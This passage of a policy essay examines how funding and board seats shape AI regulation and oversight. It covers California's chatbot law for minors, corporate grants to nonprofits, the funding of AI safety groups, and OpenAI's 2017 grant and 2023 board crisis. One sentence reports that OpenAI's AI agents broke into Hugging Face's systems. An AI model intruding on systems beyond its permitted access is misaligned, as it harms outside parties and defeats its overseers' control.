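### The critics' other objections

The letter made other strong objections. The audit reports would have gone to the attorney general, who could publish common findings but not name the companies at fault, so parents could not have found out which products had failed. A company would have had to alert parents only if its system determined that a child "will" suffer severe harm, and could have stayed silent if it reasonably believed that telling them was not in the child's interest. The measure defined severe harm as significant physical injury, which left out mental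 distress.

Other objections were weaker. The signatories opposed exemptions for voice assistants and video games, but the state's Legislative Analyst's Office lists broadly similar exemptions under SB 243. They also thought OpenAI, as a nonprofit, would probably escape the privacy rules. That seems doubtful, because a nonprofit now holds only part of OpenAI's business. OpenAI's January campaign filing lists Microsoft among the members of the company that owns 99% of OpenAI's operating arm.

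John Bennett, who runs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, was troubled by how hard the measure would be to change. The legislature could have amended it only by a two-thirds vote, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. He also complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, without groups that had lobbied alongside Common Sense for years. He told KQED, in a story LAist ran as *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, that advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and bargain it down in the legislature. Common Sense had instead traded away its strongest provision before the legislature had taken up a bill.

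Common Sense said the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not answer the letter point by point. Steyer's broader defence was that he would use any political tool that got children most of what he wanted for them. He had a reasonable case if the alternative was two rival measures. A compromise that is likely to pass can be better than a stronger law with a one-in-three chance of passing, especially when losing would mean OpenAI's version took effect.

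A bill in the legislature was a third option, and Governor Newsom had already said he wanted one. The critics thought the legislature could produce a stronger law and that the joint measure might rule that out. Common Sense had reason to distrust the legislative route, since Newsom had just vetoed its last bill after heavy lobbying. Steyer also seems to have seen the ballot measure partly as a way to hurry lawmakers along. He told reporters in January that if they quickly passed something similar, it "would save us a lot of money from running a ballot initiative".

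### Who paid, and who knew

OpenAI paid for the campaign. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), a disclosure form that policy chief Ann O'Leary signed on January 22, connects the company to a committee called the "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety". The committee's address is the same Sacramento suite that Hiltachk gave when he filed OpenAI's rival initiative.

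The San Francisco Standard investigated the coalition in April 2026, and several outlets retold its findings. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million and was then the coalition's only funder. Three of the company's lawyers set up the committee on January 8, the day before the joint announcement, according to a summary by the software company Mysterium VPN. Emails to children's groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the small print. When the coalition launched publicly on March 17, neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned the company.

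Some members said they had not known who was paying. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that one nonprofit leader spoke of "a very grimy feeling". At least two of the coalition's 14 members withdrew, and the director of the children's group Fairplay declined to join, according to Futurism.

OpenAI had publicly announced its support for the measure in January, and its name was in the committee's official title. But a small charity answering an email about child safety doesn't usually look up campaign filings first, so the coalition's list of members is poor evidence of how many groups supported OpenAI's position. OpenAI's money went to the campaign committee, and these reports give no sign that it paid Common Sense itself, so the reports are not evidence of whether company money changes what an advocacy group says.

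### From the ballot to the legislature

After Common Sense met its critics in February, the partners put the initiative on hold and turned to the legislature. They did not formally withdraw it, and the committee stayed open, so they could still threaten to go back to the voters. On March 17, the privacy group EPIC (2026) announced that it had joined a coalition, which wrote that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules" and asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely.

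In Odziemkowska and McDonnell's environmental data, companies faced less hostility after partnering with a well-connected group. OpenAI's deal instead drew new criticism, much of it from groups that had been on Common Sense's side. One case can't overturn that finding, but a partner probably offers little protection when its former allies think it has bargained away something of theirs.

Meanwhile, legislators were working on two bills, AB 2023 and Padilla's SB 1119. The Assembly committee described AB 2023 as "author-sponsored", meaning that it had no formal outside sponsor, whereas Common Sense had formally sponsored AB 1064. By mid-year, SB 1119 had tougher penalties than the joint measure. Under the bill, prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, as well as punitive damages, according to a California Legislature analysis.

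OpenAI lobbied over the bill's text, and O'Leary worked with the bill's three authors. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the discussions sometimes became heated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill's requirements on the ground that it doesn't allow users under 18.

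Among other changes to SB 1119 on Friday, August 28, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relays this from Politico, adds that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to reach the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and nobody has shown that OpenAI obtained the change. But in a letter dated the same day, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill, which it said built on the company's own work, including the joint ballot measure.

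The legislature passed SB 1119 the following Monday, and Newsom signed it on September 10 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots* that the law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful output, including romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates children from friends and family.

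The new law regulates how chatbots behave. Unlike Common Sense's first proposal, it does not bar children from every chatbot capable of sexual talk, and it does not address phones. It requires audits but keeps the reports confidential, much as the joint measure would have, although the attorney general must publish an annual summary from 2028. Advertisers cannot use what children tell a chatbot, but they can still show children labelled advertisements that fit the topic of conversation.

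A child, parent or guardian can still sue, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), though in fewer situations than the earlier draft allowed. The legislature can amend the law by a simple majority.

### Did the partnership constrain OpenAI?

OpenAI changed its public position. In 2025 it lobbied against AB 1064 and argued that state AI laws would confuse and burden companies, but a year later it supported a state law with mandatory audits and legal liability. It also changed its product, launching ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter default settings and parental controls, on August 18. It's less clear how much better the product is for children. In October a watchdog found that it still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting, acted like an always-available friend and lacked several of the promised safety features (Maxwell, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit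 Engagement*).

The new law also requires OpenAI to pay for audits and forgo some advertising, and it exposes the company to lawsuits. No public estimate of the total cost exists, but the burden is lighter because rivals that serve teenagers must follow the same rules. The $10 million pledge is a poor measure of what OpenAI gave up, since a contested ballot campaign could have cost the company many times as much.

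The partnership is harder to credit with these changes. Newsom had promised a bill, Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had each carried one before, and by March at least seven families were suing OpenAI, so California would probably have passed some chatbot law in 2026 anyway. Common Sense's threat to take the issue to voters very likely led OpenAI to negotiate and may have made legislators move faster, but Common Sense made that threat while it was still OpenAI's opponent.

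The best argument for the partnership is that it publicly committed OpenAI to age checks, independent audits and limits on advertising in January. The company would have found it awkward to fight these measures in the summer, and its August letter lists all three among the provisions it supported. OpenAI had made no such commitment on family lawsuits, and legislators weakened that part of the bill at the last minute.

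Common Sense clearly softened its demands, since it accepted a weaker right to sue than existing law gave. It kept criticising the industry, and its January announcement still called companion chatbots unsafe for anyone under 18. OpenAI also changed its position, so co-optation is too strong a word for the whole episode, though it comes close to describing the terms on lawsuits. Groups outside the deal did much to keep those terms from becoming law. If the joint measure had gone to the ballot and passed, Californian families would have lost a right to sue that they had gained only months earlier. The legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote to restore it, and the courts might still have blocked it.

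## Money from companies and from their investors

OpenAI funded a ballot campaign, but many companies give directly to advocacy groups. Thousands of nonprofits accept such gifts, and researchers have compared the gifts with what the recipients told governments. AI safety groups rely more on a few wealthy donors than on companies. Some of those donors have invested in AI companies, and by late 2026 the companies' shares were worth enough to change who funds the field.

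### Influence without instructions

A donor can change what officials hear without asking anyone to say anything different. Suppose ten small groups work on AI policy. Five want companies to need a licence before they train a powerful model, and five prefer voluntary standards. A company that dislikes licensing gives $1 million a year to each group that prefers voluntary standards. After a few years those groups have lawyers and a Washington office, and officials hear from them far more often than from the other five, even though no group has changed its position.

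A grant can also lead to silence on some issues. If a company pays a group to study cyberattacks, the staff will spend their time on cyberattacks and may never examine the company's lobbying. This can happen even if the staff feel no pressure. The silence is also hard to detect, because an outsider would have to know what the group would otherwise have written.

The need to renew a grant puts more direct pressure on a group. Suppose a single donor provides $1.2 million of a group's $2 million budget. If the director thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that grant by 10 percentage points, publishing it has an expected cost of $120,000 (0.1 × $1.2 million), about enough to employ a researcher. If ten donors gave $200,000 each and only one might take offence, the expected cost would be $20,000. This pressure exists even if the donor would not mind the criticism, because the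 calculation depends on the director's estimate of the risk.

Sincere groups, like all those in the licensing example, can mislead officials who don't know where the money came from, and so can an insincere director who shelves a report to protect a grant.

### Corporate gifts and comments on US regulations

US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finalizing it. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by large companies' charitable foundations. Their sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had each commented at least once. All the nonprofits had received a grant from one of the foundations.

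The researchers tested whether a company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule after the company gave the nonprofit money. A drug company tends to give to health charities, and both comment on health rules, so a simple comparison would find a link even if the money had no effect. They therefore compared each pair with itself in other years. On average, 0.175% of all possible pairs commented on the same rule in a given year. The likelihood was 0.133 percentage points higher when the company had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before, an increase equal to 76% of the average. The increase was 46% of the average when the researchers also allowed for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active.

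The percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. With a recent gift, about one more pair in 750 commented on the same rule, a difference of 0.133 percentage points. The gap was 1.167 points before the researchers compared each pair with itself over time, so nearly nine-tenths of it came from which companies give to which groups. But this method can't detect the influence of a company that gives to the same group every year, because there is no year without a gift to compare.

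The researchers also used software to score how similar the two comments were. After a recent gift, a pair's comments were more similar than usual for that pair by about 6% of a standard deviation, a small difference that passed only a lenient statistical test. They also compared tone, in case nonprofits were using a company's vocabulary to argue against it. They found no sign of that, but the nonprofits' tone didn't become more like the companies' either.

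The timing is better evidence of influence. In the strictest version of the analysis, gifts made the year before a comment were linked to joint commenting, but gifts made the year after were not. Interests that two organisations share for years would link gifts in both years to joint commenting. The timing might still have another explanation, which is that companies give just when a nonprofit agrees with them about a coming rule. Bertrand and colleagues seem to doubt that companies target their gifts so precisely, though they concede that their data can't rule this out.

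Their examples show how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes home lending to poor and minority families. The next year both objected to a proposed mortgage rule, arguing that many borrowers couldn't afford the down payments. The institute had its own reason to object, since lenders would have turned away the families it works for. A US association of children's dentists seems more likely to have changed its position. It had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation it described the evidence as "unclear".

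Sincere or not, grantees' comments seem to help the company. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment, by 16% of a standard deviation. In such cases, agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company 33% more often. An official who doesn't know about the grant will probably treat the nonprofit's comment as an independent second opinion. Monsanto funded groups to argue against a ban on its weedkiller Roundup, and one of its executives wrote in an email that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

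Most corporate giving probably isn't politically motivated. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, a companion study by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), estimated that 6.3% of it may be, though even that equaled about a third of what companies spent on federal lobbying.

### Drug makers and patient groups

Medical researchers have compared groups' positions more directly, but with weaker designs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drafted guidelines that discouraged doctors from prescribing opioids for chronic pain, and Lin and colleagues (2017) analysed the letters that 158 organisations sent in response. Groups with money from opioid makers were more likely to oppose the guidelines than groups with no health-industry money, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors' Groups Blocked Opioid Reform*. But Anson reports in *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines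 Study* that only 38% of the groups with money from opioid makers were opposed.

Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*, obtained separate figures for the patient groups in Lin's sample. Fifteen of the 17 groups without industry money supported the guidelines, compared with four of the nine with money from opioid makers. A gap that large would occur about 3% of the time if funding and opinion were unrelated. None of the nine disclosed the funding in its submission.

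That doesn't show that the money changed anyone's opinion. Patients who relied on opioids had good reason to fear the guidelines, as opioid makers did to fund groups that spoke for those patients. Anson, who edits a news site about chronic pain, also accused the two main researchers of bias against opioids and of a conflict of interest of their own.

Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of patient groups. Between 20% and 83% of groups took money from drug or device companies, depending on the study, and about 27% of the funded groups disclosed it on their websites. According to the rapid review *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, most patient groups don't depend on that money, but a few do.

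Only four of the 26 studies examined whether groups' positions correlated with their funding. In one, all six groups with industry funding backed a European proposal to give drug companies a larger role in informing patients, while none of five unfunded groups did. The funded and unfunded groups barely differed on two related questions about advertising. In another study, 110 of 147 groups (75%) that opposed a plan to cut US drug costs had industry funding. But that share is within the usual range for patient groups, and the study gave no figure for groups that supported the plan.

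The remaining study, on breast cancer screening, is the only one that measured what groups left out. The researchers listed 17 facts about the possible harms of mammograms and looked for them on 16 groups' websites. Unfunded groups mentioned ten of the facts on average, and funded groups mentioned fewer than four. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance.

Fabbri and colleagues rated the evidence on groups' positions as very low in quality and warned that companies may have picked groups that already agreed with them. Evidence from Canada also suggests that groups can agree with companies without being paid. Between 2013 and 2018, patient groups that advised on whether public plans should cover a drug almost always said yes, whether or not they had taken money from drug makers.

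All 26 studies in the review covered a single period, so they cannot separate influence from prior agreement. *Hall of Mirrors* compares each pair with itself over time, which accounts for agreement that lasts for years but not for agreement on one particular rule. A better design would use money that arrives or stops for reasons unrelated to the group's views. This happened in AI safety when the charitable Future Fund collapsed in 2022 along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and grantees faced demands to return money, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* A researcher could compare what those grantees wrote about AI companies before and after the collapse.

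### Who pays for AI safety work

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that it has given more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $580 million to AI safety, including the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

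Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it pays for work on Anthropic.

The figures in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter post, are less reliable. The post gives $336 million as both Coefficient Giving's total for AI safety since 2017 and its total for all causes since 2011. The second total is wrong by billions. The post also describes a $37.8 billion pledge as "roughly seven times" the $336 million, when it is more than a hundred times as large. Its claim that Coefficient Giving provides 30% to 40% of the field's tracked funding appears alongside the same $336 million figure, so it needs checking too.

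The same caution applies to its figures on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has invested in Anthropic. The post says the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, has given $150 million since 2019. It also names him as the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices.

The OpenAI Foundation is much larger on paper. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, January 2026) valued its assets at about $130 billion, mostly a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. The foundation and the company shared all but one board member. The foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the US requirement that most large private foundations pay out 5% of their assets a year, which would be about $6.5 billion.

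By then the foundation had announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 community nonprofits, about 0.03% of its assets. It had also promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without a timetable. OpenAI started a separate $2 million programme for research on AI's harms, which some critics called "grantwashing". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasted the arrangement with that of California's health insurers, which in the 1990s had to put their charitable assets into independent foundations before becoming for-profit companies.

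#### The Anthropic shares

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 created several more pools of money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes them using the company's securities filing and TechCrunch's estimate of staff pledges. The table shows each pool's value at the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

| Pool of shares | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | Earliest large gifts |
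|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | A fund that the company owns | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | $21 billion plus $49 billion | Mainly individual employees | Spring 2027 for most staff |
| Founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Each of the seven founders | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Staff pledges are closer to becoming gifts, but many employees will probably use donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts that let a donor take a tax deduction now and choose recipients later, with no deadline for paying the money out.

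Nobody has said how much will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in a widely shared May post that wealth from AI companies would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Pollard gives the yearly figure as at least $37 billion and calls it napkin math. The figure covers every cause and counts what people intend to give. But AI safety is a small field, and 1% of the fund, the staff pledges and the match would be $1.4 billion, about two and a half times the total The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives for Coefficient Giving.

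Some company money already goes to advocates. Canelakes reports that in 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### From Facebook shares to Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that tests whether AI companies' safety methods work, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient Giving recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna fund with money from his Facebook fortune, pays for them. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.

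The donors' conflict of interest is unusual because they invested in OpenAI's rival, Anthropic, which might benefit from harsh findings about OpenAI. If the stake had any influence, it would tend to make Redwood too hard on OpenAI and too soft on Anthropic. Nothing in these reports suggests that it did either, and the couple have given up any personal profit. But readers of a Redwood report on Anthropic would reasonably want to know about the stake.

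*Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses Redwood to show how fragile such groups are. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop may reflect accounting, since US nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year a donor promises it. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had savings to draw on. At that rate $36 million would last about twelve years, though the lab has probably grown. A long grant lets its staff go years without thinking about renewal, but they will still have one main donor to satisfy when it runs out.

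### Does scrutiny depend on share prices?

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative" of AI companies' valuations, a derivative being a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The groups that examine the companies depend on philanthropy, and much of the new philanthropic money will be shares in those same companies. If those shares lose value, the groups will have less money for scrutiny.

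The Public Benefit Fund's stake lost about $8 billion between the close of Anthropic's first day of trading and November 23, two trading days later. But AI safety groups could withstand a large fall in the share price. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, 1% of the pools in the example above would still exceed everything Coefficient Giving has spent on AI safety. A fall would do more damage to groups that had already hired people, counting on pledges.

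It would be more troubling if groups held back findings that could lower the share price, but few researchers would bury a major finding for the amount their group stood to lose. Suppose a damning report cut Anthropic's shares by 5%. The Public Benefit Fund's stake would lose about $3.7 billion, but a group with a $1 million grant would lose only $50,000 if grants shrank in proportion.

The donors would lose far more, and they decide whom to fund. An Anthropic employee may gladly pay for tests of Anthropic's models, since good tests could make the company safer and more trusted. The same employee is less likely to fund a campaign to halt the training of powerful models, because a halt would destroy much of the value of their shares. So the most likely effect is selection, in which technical research and testing get plenty of money and groups such as PauseAI get much less. That could happen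 even if every donor gave sincerely.

#### Reasons to worry less

Coefficient Giving, the largest existing funder, does not depend on AI employees for its money. Moskovitz, who funds it, made his fortune at Facebook, although Facebook's parent company, Meta, now develops AI models too. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want [companies] regulating themselves". Pollard reports that Berger also expects other funders to grow and doesn't think his own will be "overwhelmingly dominant".

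Groups can spread their risk by seeking donors outside the usual AI safety funders, as METR has done. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists, who try to direct donations where they do the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A group with several donors has less to lose by offending one of them, though this helps less if all the donors hold shares in the same company.

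A group can also refuse company money, as EDF did with McDonald's. But a rule against company money may not cover gifts from employees, and a donor-advised fund can pass on a gift without naming the donor. Bertrand and colleagues left executives' personal gifts out of their study because they couldn't trace them. Anthropic's staff and founders may soon give far more than the company gives in cash, so a group that wants to be independent of Anthropic will also need a policy on gifts from its staff and founders.

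Some grantees criticise the companies their money comes from. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. PICO received $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation, with no limits on advocacy beyond those that US law sets for charities. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would stay in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to expand its grantmaking, though that is a fairly comfortable demand for a grantee to make.

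SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to roughly 1.7 out of 5, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Anthropic still ranks first among the companies SaferAI scores, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic may well deserve first place. The repeated downgrades would be hard to explain if Tallinn's investment were protecting the company.

#### How much of this is known

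There is very little evidence that money has changed what any AI safety group says. The ownership ties are real and mostly public, but the claim that they bias anyone's judgement is inferred from those ties and from studies of other industries. PICO and SaferAI are some evidence against that claim, but they are only two cases, and a group that had softened its criticism to keep a grant would be unlikely to tell a reporter. Most Anthropic employees can't give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so researchers still have time to record groups' positions before that money arrives.

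Public First Action is the most direct case, because the company itself gives the money and the group lobbies on laws that would bind the company. Anthropic presumably chose it because the two already agreed on much. Anthropic also announced the gift, so lawmakers can take it into account, whereas the regulators in *Hall of Mirrors* may not have known who was paying. When lawmakers take up a safeguard that Anthropic opposes, it should become clearer whether the $40 million gave Anthropic influence over the group or only helped an ally reach more people.

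## Seats on company boards

Safety groups can also fund AI companies, and may gain a board vote by doing so. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Directors have rights that advisers and protesters lack, but those rights can give them less power than they seem to, because the people who can block or undo a board's decision are often not on the board.

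### What a director controls

A board hires the chief executive, supervises the company's leaders and can dismiss them. It decides by majority vote. One director on a board of seven can ask for documents and question executives, but loses any vote in which four of the other six disagree. Directors usually have other jobs, so they get most of their information about the company from the executives they supervise. A lone safety advocate may share public responsibility for decisions without controlling them, as Selznick found TVA's farmers' associations did.

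In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the company often pays directors partly in shares. Anthropic explains its own unusual arrangements in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it argues that shareholders' powers and share-based pay push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their own successors.

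People without a vote on a board can still defeat its decisions. Staff can resign, investors can refuse to put in more money, and suppliers can stop extending credit. Suppose a board delays a new model by six months, and most of the company's 500 researchers think this is a mistake. If nobody else will hire them on similar terms, they will probably complain but stay. But if a rival offers all 500 the same pay and enough computing power, they can leave and build a similar model there. The delay would then achieve very little, even though the board kept all its legal powers.

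### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal. Open Philanthropy would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support, and Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

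Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to press for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and for analysis of the policy problems AI might create. He also wanted the company to focus on high-quality basic research, which could as easily make AI more powerful as safer.

Open Philanthropy openly wanted influence, writing that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected AI to matter most if transformative systems arrived within about 20 years, and it thought OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Only a few organisations were openly trying to build such systems, advancing the research and employing top researchers, and Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two that fitted best. It argued that close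 involvement with one of them would make safety research more respectable, give safety researchers better careers and teach Open Philanthropy about the field.

Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it had earlier disagreed with OpenAI, which launched with an emphasis on distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had moved closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

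People at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which let readers discount its judgement accordingly but did not make that judgement independent. It had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI, though it had also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations.

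Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one before any renewal. Each year it would ask whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, how far OpenAI's leaders agreed with it about risk, and whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities and/or changes in our thinking". The last question is close to the right test of influence, but the "and/or" means the partnership could pass if OpenAI changed nothing and instead persuaded its funder to change its views. Before renewing, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

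### Did the seat or the money matter?

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published its answers. A defender of the grant reviewed correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, then wrote that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. The defender added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed, and that legal limits might restrict what anyone could say. This account is evidence that Karnofsky tried to influence OpenAI, but it doesn't identify a decision that would have been different without him.

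The same defender recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and later its chief executive, would have liked Open Philanthropy to take the seat but didn't need it to, and that young organisations often give their large funders a seat. If this account is right, OpenAI gave up little by offering it. Altman may have shared Karnofsky's aims, or he may not have expected one director to obstruct him.

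Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, later defended the grant in an interview. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He said the grant had been largely about taking part in early decisions, and he did not count it among the funder's worse grants. His argument is much weaker if no other company would have pushed AI forward as hard as OpenAI did.

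Critics think the $30 million sped OpenAI up. The defender thought it more likely that, without the grant, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and brought forward its next fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, both of which came in 2019. On this account, the grant kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for a little longer. Other early donors might also have given more without it. OpenAI's founding backers had pledged up to $1 billion, and the defender saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant.

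One critic replied that frontier research is partly luck. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. With $100 million, OpenAI would have had about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an extra $30 million would have raised that to about 73%. With the full $1 billion, it would have been almost certain to succeed either way, so the grant would have made almost no difference.

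The defender thought the urn was a bad analogy because investors also back companies for a good story and smaller successes along the way. That weakens the critic's case but does not refute it. The dispute depends mainly on how much of the pledged billion OpenAI could really have spent, which the two sides did not settle. The approval of a leading safety funder may also have helped OpenAI recruit researchers who worried about AI, though nobody has measured this. The money probably had a small effect on OpenAI's speed, and it could have either sped the company up or slowed it down.

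### November 2023

By 2023 Karnofsky had left the board. The nonprofit's directors now controlled a for-profit company whose largest investor and main supplier of computing was Microsoft. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and two people with ties to the safety community. Helen Toner was an AI policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had served on the board of an effective altruism charity.

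Some of the best evidence about what happened next comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026. Toner testified that it began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She described a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than one decisive act. She also said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board knowing little.

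Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had similar complaints. She testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave little further explanation. Murati became interim chief executive. Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Click2Houston (2026).

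After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and the staff who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever changed sides and called for Altman's return. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

People still disagree about how far the dismissal was about safety. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. Stokel-Walker (2026) cites a later independent review in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. The two accounts overlap, since directors who can't trust the chief executive can't supervise safety either. But the board did not try to stop a particular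 model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of whether a board could stop one.

Both sides also used the testimony in court. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI played recordings of McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders had thought massive outside investment was necessary. The jury found against Musk on May 18. The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

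#### The lever that failed

The directors had the legal power and the votes to dismiss the chief executive. They did so, and no court reversed them. They failed because they could not keep the staff. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and the computing power to continue their work, and without these employees the board would have controlled very little.

Employees had money at stake as well as loyalties. By the time of the trial, Joshua Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million, and Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The shares were worth a great deal in 2023 too. The board's silence probably also hurt it. Murati's testimony suggests that at least one senior executive shared some of the board's concerns. If the directors had shown staff their evidence, they might have kept more of their support, but they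 might also have given Altman time to organise.

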